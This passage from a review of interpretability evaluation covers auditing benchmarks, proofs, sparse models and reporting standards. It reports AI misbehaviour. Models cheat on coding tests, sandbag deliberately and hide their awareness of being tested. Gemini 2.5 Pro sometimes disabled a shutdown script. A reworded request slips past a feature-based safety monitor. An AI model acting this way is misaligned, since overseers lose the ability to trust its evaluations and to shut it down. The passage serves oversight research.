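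The tools that read activations often found something relevant that the agent then failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. The autoencoder helped more with a bias against AI regulation. Its features about regulation raised the number of runs in which the agent found the bias from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16, but the agent found it in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two questioning tools.

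The honesty direction was counterproductive because models steered with it often confessed to things they had not done, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might have ignored them, so the results measure how useful a tool was to this particular agent, which is not quite the same as how much information the tool extracted.

Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent reports one where none exists. An agent with ten guesses may also sometimes be right by luck. One could estimate how often this happens by asking an agent for ten guesses about a model it had never examined.

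Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did include innocent models. Auditors had to decide which of five language models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Two were, and the other three performed honestly but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. At first the auditors classified one of the five correctly, accusing all three innocent models and missing one of the guilty ones. After further work with more powerful methods, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

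One team and five models are too few to show much about how often auditors would fail in general. But the result does show that a test in which every model is sandbagging would miss an important problem, false alarms. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also flagged models that were not sandbagging, and the auditors had trouble deciding which results to believe.

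### A signal for test awareness

Unlike a secret loyalty, which is present in every conversation, awareness of being tested can come and go. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check their measurements of this awareness because nobody knew when the model had recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that information in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

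Researchers trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They told Qwen that it belonged to this family, and trained it not to mention tests or the symbol in its written reasoning. The symbol then served as a label for whether Qwen believed each conversation was a test. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a well-known set of exam questions, and in 14.8% of answers to messages from ordinary users.

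The researchers tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles, and 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into words the model is likely to produce later. They built all of these on the original Qwen so that none could learn what the symbol meant. None predicted the symbol reliably.

This is discouraging, because the cues the model relied on were often obvious. But the symbol may be an imperfect label. When the instructions stated outright that the conversation was a test, the symbol appeared in 94.3% of answers on one collection of harmful requests, but in only 6.3% on a collection of harmful tasks for agents and 0.4% in one set of staged workplace scenarios. A missing symbol is therefore poor evidence that the model was unaware of the test, and a probe that correctly detected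 awareness when the symbol was missing would be marked wrong.

### Whether planted faults resemble learned ones

Some planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, which makes all these results less useful. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its activations, so a planted behaviour may stand out where a tendency acquired over months of ordinary training would not. Adebayo and colleagues' faulty networks also relied almost completely on the cue. A real classifier might rely only slightly on a hospital tag, enough to cause some wrong diagnoses but not to dominate a map.

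Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their opponents trained the models directly to deceive auditors, which would not happen with a fault that arose by accident in training. A model that had its own reasons for sandbagging might also reveal them in its written reasoning. Even within one benchmark, success depends heavily on how the faults were planted. Across all its tools, AuditBench's agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, though both types had the same 14 behaviours.

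Planted faults are also limited to things a person can describe, such as a tag, a loyalty or a rule about race, because a researcher has to think of a fault before planting it. Better training methods won't remove this limit. Networks also learn patterns that people have no words for, like the invisible changes to pixels that Ilyas and colleagues found. A tool could find every fault on these benchmarks and still be useless for finding such patterns.

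### Agents that may remember the answer

Researchers sometimes use an answer that other people have already found instead of planting one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of six published circuits, including the one for Mary and John, and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent proposed hypotheses, chose and ran about 14 experiments per component, such as activation patching on sentences it wrote, and revised its hypotheses. Another language model then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

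The agent did fairly well. So did a simpler system that got a fixed set of results and wrote its description in one step, which made the researchers wonder what the test was measuring. They asked Claude to describe the circuit for Mary and John without running any experiments, and it listed the attention heads by number and described their roles. It had not mentioned recognising the task while it was working, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, so nobody reading them would have suspected that it could describe the circuit without experiments. For some other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

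To find out how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy fell sharply once α was above 0.7. If the agent were only reciting from memory, its accuracy would have stayed the same even at α = 1, where the results are pure noise, so it was using the results. But it could still have relied on memory, using the results only to decide which of several remembered roles fits a component. Noise would lower its accuracy in that case too.

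The published answers aren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent would have lost marks for correctly doubting the published label.

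Their alternative does not require a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. The researchers swap the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, then separately the weights that determine what it passes on, and measure how much each swap changes the model's next-token predictions. They define the distance between the heads as the average of the two changes.

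The agent also sorts the heads into groups with the same function, and these distances can show whether the groups make sense. For each head, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5, and a head in the wrong group has a negative score. Across the five circuits tested, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In all but one circuit, groups that scored better tended to agree more with the published ones.

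An agent's memory of published findings is less of a problem here, since the score comes from the model's behaviour and not from a paper. But the score measures only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly and described every group wrongly would score the same as one that also got the descriptions right. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems unsolved. Researchers could test the descriptions as well by using newly trained networks with planted circuits, because no agent could have read the answers.

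## Ways to reduce errors: proofs, readable designs and reporting rules

Researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Some have therefore tried to turn explanations into proofs. Others train networks that are easier to explain, or ask for stricter reporting of explanations of ordinary networks.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

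In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head and no layers of neurons. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The researchers then worked out how the networks do it. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for the input (10, 20, 41, 42) the head gives 42 about 3.4 times as much weight as 41, and almost ignores 10 and 20. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of the four numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

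To test this explanation, Gross and colleagues asked how much of the networks' accuracy they could prove with its help. The simplest proof, which doesn't use the explanation, is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows so quickly with their length that checking them all soon becomes impractical.

An explanation shortens the proof by letting the computer check many inputs at once. For example, if one of these networks is right on (10, 10, 42, 30), (20, 20, 42, 30) and a few similar inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on (10, 20, 42, 30). According to the explanation, the order of the numbers hardly matters, so the computer can assume the worst order instead of trying each one. The proof also assumes the most damaging values possible for everything else the explanation leaves out.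 It counts an input as correct only if the network would still be right under these assumptions, so the proved accuracy can be lower than the true accuracy but never higher.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Both columns matter, because trying every input gives the best bound without any understanding of the network. A good explanation makes the proof much shorter while lowering the proved accuracy only a little. Many of the shortest proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The proved accuracy tended to be higher in networks where this assumption was closer to the truth, even though the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi,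 therefore describes such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at the explanation.

A low bound is harder to interpret, because the proof may be weak even if the explanation is good. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, and for every input one part is 5 and the other is 0, but which part is 5 varies. The score is always 5, but a proof that assumes the worst for each part separately shows only that it is at least 0. Gross and colleagues found a trick that avoids some of this loss. Without it, the bound for the same networks and explanation fell from the 70.2% in the table to 34.9%.

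These losses accumulate. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, proofs of this kind will be very hard to extend to a network with dozens of layers. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, which seems realistic but gives up the certainty that makes proofs attractive.

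### Bounds on replacement models

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) got proofs to work on parts of real language models by narrowing the question to how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can deviate from the part of the model it imitates.

Let S be a set of activations around those for a given sentence, large enough to include the activations for reworded versions of it. A transcoder is within δ of the original neurons on S if, for every *h* in S,

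largest entry of |original(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ

For a sparse autoencoder, original(h) is *h*. In the earlier example, where the transcoder output (2.5, 4.2) instead of (3, 4), δ must be at least 0.5.

S has infinitely many members, so the software calculates with ranges. If one activation lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 1, their difference lies between 0 and 2. Carrying such ranges through both networks gives a value of δ that certainly holds, though it may be larger than necessary. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on δ.

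In GPT-2, the gap was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. The values from the search grew too, so loose proofs can't fully explain the increase. For the sparse autoencoder in layer 1, Ladner and Althoff proved a typical δ of less than 1. Rewording the input changed the model's own activations by about as much, so a δ of this size is not small. They retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the whole range of possible errors. This lowered the proved bound by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14.

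They also tested whether the features that people would read stay the same when the wording changes. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, and divided the number shared by the number that appeared in either list. After they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder fell to 0.27 in the worst layer, which means the lists shared eight or nine features. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two features. The worst layers of the other eight sets of autoencoders and transcoders scored between 0.37 and 0.70 on the one-word test.

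A faithful explanation should change if the model itself responds differently to the new wording, so these figures don't necessarily show that the explanations are wrong. The model's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. High overlap isn't sufficient either, since a replacement model that always displayed the same 20 features would explain nothing despite having perfect overlap.

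Even for the retrained autoencoder, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features survive every rewording in the set. They attribute this to the model's own fragility, which is plausible. But the count is hard to interpret because an autoencoder with about 14 active features will usually have some inactive ones in its top 20. Repeating the test on paraphrases that barely affect the model's output would be more informative.

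In their most alarming example, a request to explain how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, all four features related to biology disappeared from the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have missed the request. But this example is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers found it by searching among blends of activations from reworded sentences, and there may be no real sentence that produces such a blend.

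The proofs so far cover one layer at a time. For a proof to cover a whole model, each block's outputs would have to fall within the range of inputs for which the next block's bound holds. In layer 6 of GPT-2, that input range is still about five times too small.

Even a very small δ would not show that a replacement model uses the same steps as the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small logical network whose steps the researchers knew. A cross-layer transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations with the same result. If this happened with a language model that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the explanation might show only a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

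### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use models they can read directly. A simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. Rudin also argued that a readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one, or nearly so, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns.

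Using a simple, readable model removes the risk of an unfaithful explanation, though people can still misread a faithful one, as they did with the weights of the model that priced New York flats. Critics usually reply that simple models can't handle images or language well enough. Lobet and Chiaromonte agree that linear models can't, and like many others they try to make one part of a neural network readable instead.

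Concept-bottleneck models are a popular design of this type. The first stage estimates concepts that experts chose, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. The second stage predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the prediction changes. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which such corrections significantly improved predictions of knee arthritis. They also point out that concepts chosen for one task rarely suit another.

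The estimates can carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose they are scores from 0 to 1, and the hospital with the sickest patients puts a metal token in its X-rays. The first stage could score bone spurs at 0.90 without the token and 0.99 with it. A doctor would read both scores as "bone spurs present", but the second stage could learn to predict severe disease only when the score is above 0.95. The model would then rely on the token, while its explanation would mention only bone spurs.

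Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop this, but in a model with many concepts the first stage could still encode extra information in unusual combinations of them. Researchers can check for extra information by training a new second stage on doctors' own yes-or-no labels. If the new stage predicts less accurately than the original, the scores probably contained more information than the labels, though the extra information might be legitimate, like the size of the spurs.

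Lobet and Chiaromonte had a similar problem with a network that multiplies each pixel by a coefficient and adds up the results. In the version whose maps were hardly better than chance, the early layers apparently determined the answer, and the later layers passed it along in coefficients that a reader couldn't interpret. When the researchers gave the later layers a structure suited to spatial patterns, the maps picked out the right shapes.

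### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a whole language model easier to read. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which a person could trace.

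They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

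Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so Gao and colleagues expected the model to predict one bracket instead of two on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake, two brackets instead of one. Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and this one led to surprising predictions that could easily have been wrong.

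Other circuits found by the same kind of search may be less reliable. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that did the nonsensical task of following a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". The search found one with about 30 components that was more than 95% accurate. A circuit for the sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10. The search can apparently build a circuit for a task the model never learned, just by choosing what to remove.

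Drori also used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used to search for circuits, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first person's gender. Many of the circuits instead took the opposite of the second person's gender and got these sentences wrong.

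Drori blames the search rather than the sparse weights. Part of the problem may be that Drori set the removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. One reader of Drori's post proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which removed components to switch back on to do the most damage. This is close to the worst-case assumption in Gross and colleagues' proofs.

Some evidence suggests that sparse models are readable even without a search for circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explained a substantial share of the nonzero weights one by one, far more than in an ordinary model.

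The main drawback is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to catch up. They also haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope instead to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two sets of activations. In a first test, they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. But a sparse model used this way is a replacement model, so it needs the same checks as a transcoder.

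### What researchers should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow for explaining networks as they are. Suppose that someone claims that one layer of a language model represents whether a film review is favourable. The researcher should then:

1. State the question, including which inputs it covers, what form the explanation may take and how to measure its errors. In this case, the explanation might be a linear probe, tested by its accuracy on new reviews.
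2. Report how well the best explanation fits. If even the best linear probe does badly, a different kind of explanation may be necessary.
3. Check whether other explanations fit equally well, and report all of them if they do.
4. Repeat the analysis with resampled reviews, new random starts and other reasonable settings, and report how much the result varies.
5. Compare the result with baselines.
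6. State the scope of the claim, such as whether it concerns what the layer contains or what the model uses.

There are other baselines besides fully random networks and shuffled labels. Randomising only one block of layers tests whether a result depends on what that block learned. Randomly rotating the activations preserves the distances between them but mixes the neurons, so it can test whether individual neurons differ from random combinations of neurons.

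Méloux and colleagues think these checks need not take much computation, even for large models. The usual methods for studying a network don't require retraining it, several of the baselines take no more than one run of it, and resampling can reuse stored activations. That seems fair for baselines and resampling, but the exhaustive search for equally good explanations that worked on the tiny XOR network would be impossible in a large language model. There, researchers can at most report the alternatives they tried.

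The workflow also doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a question that favours a particular explanation, though readers can see the choice. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work because it is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals involving future models. One example is finding an objective that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

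The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on designs with lower reconstruction error. It now regards this as a mistake, because nobody knew what a lower error would allow them to do. The team learned much more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

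Their main example of useful work on a model's internals comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better.

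In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that demanding practical results within ten years discourages basic science, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he had worked it out. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team allows curiosity-driven projects but wants them to end with a testable prediction, which seems reasonable.

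*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which also favours pragmatism, points out that a test of usefulness without a baseline can also produce an impressive result from nothing. Disturbing Sonnet 4.5's activations in almost any direction might make the model behave worse. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show how much of the 8% depends on the particular direction the researchers chose. The DeepMind team recognises that side effects are a central difficulty and insists on comparing new methods with simpler ones, but this comparison shows only which method is more useful. Researchers also need a case where the effect should be absent to check whether either method's result means what it seems to mean.

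An explanation can be useful but false, like Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heat map. Someone trying to repair the model would learn nothing from that map about what to change.
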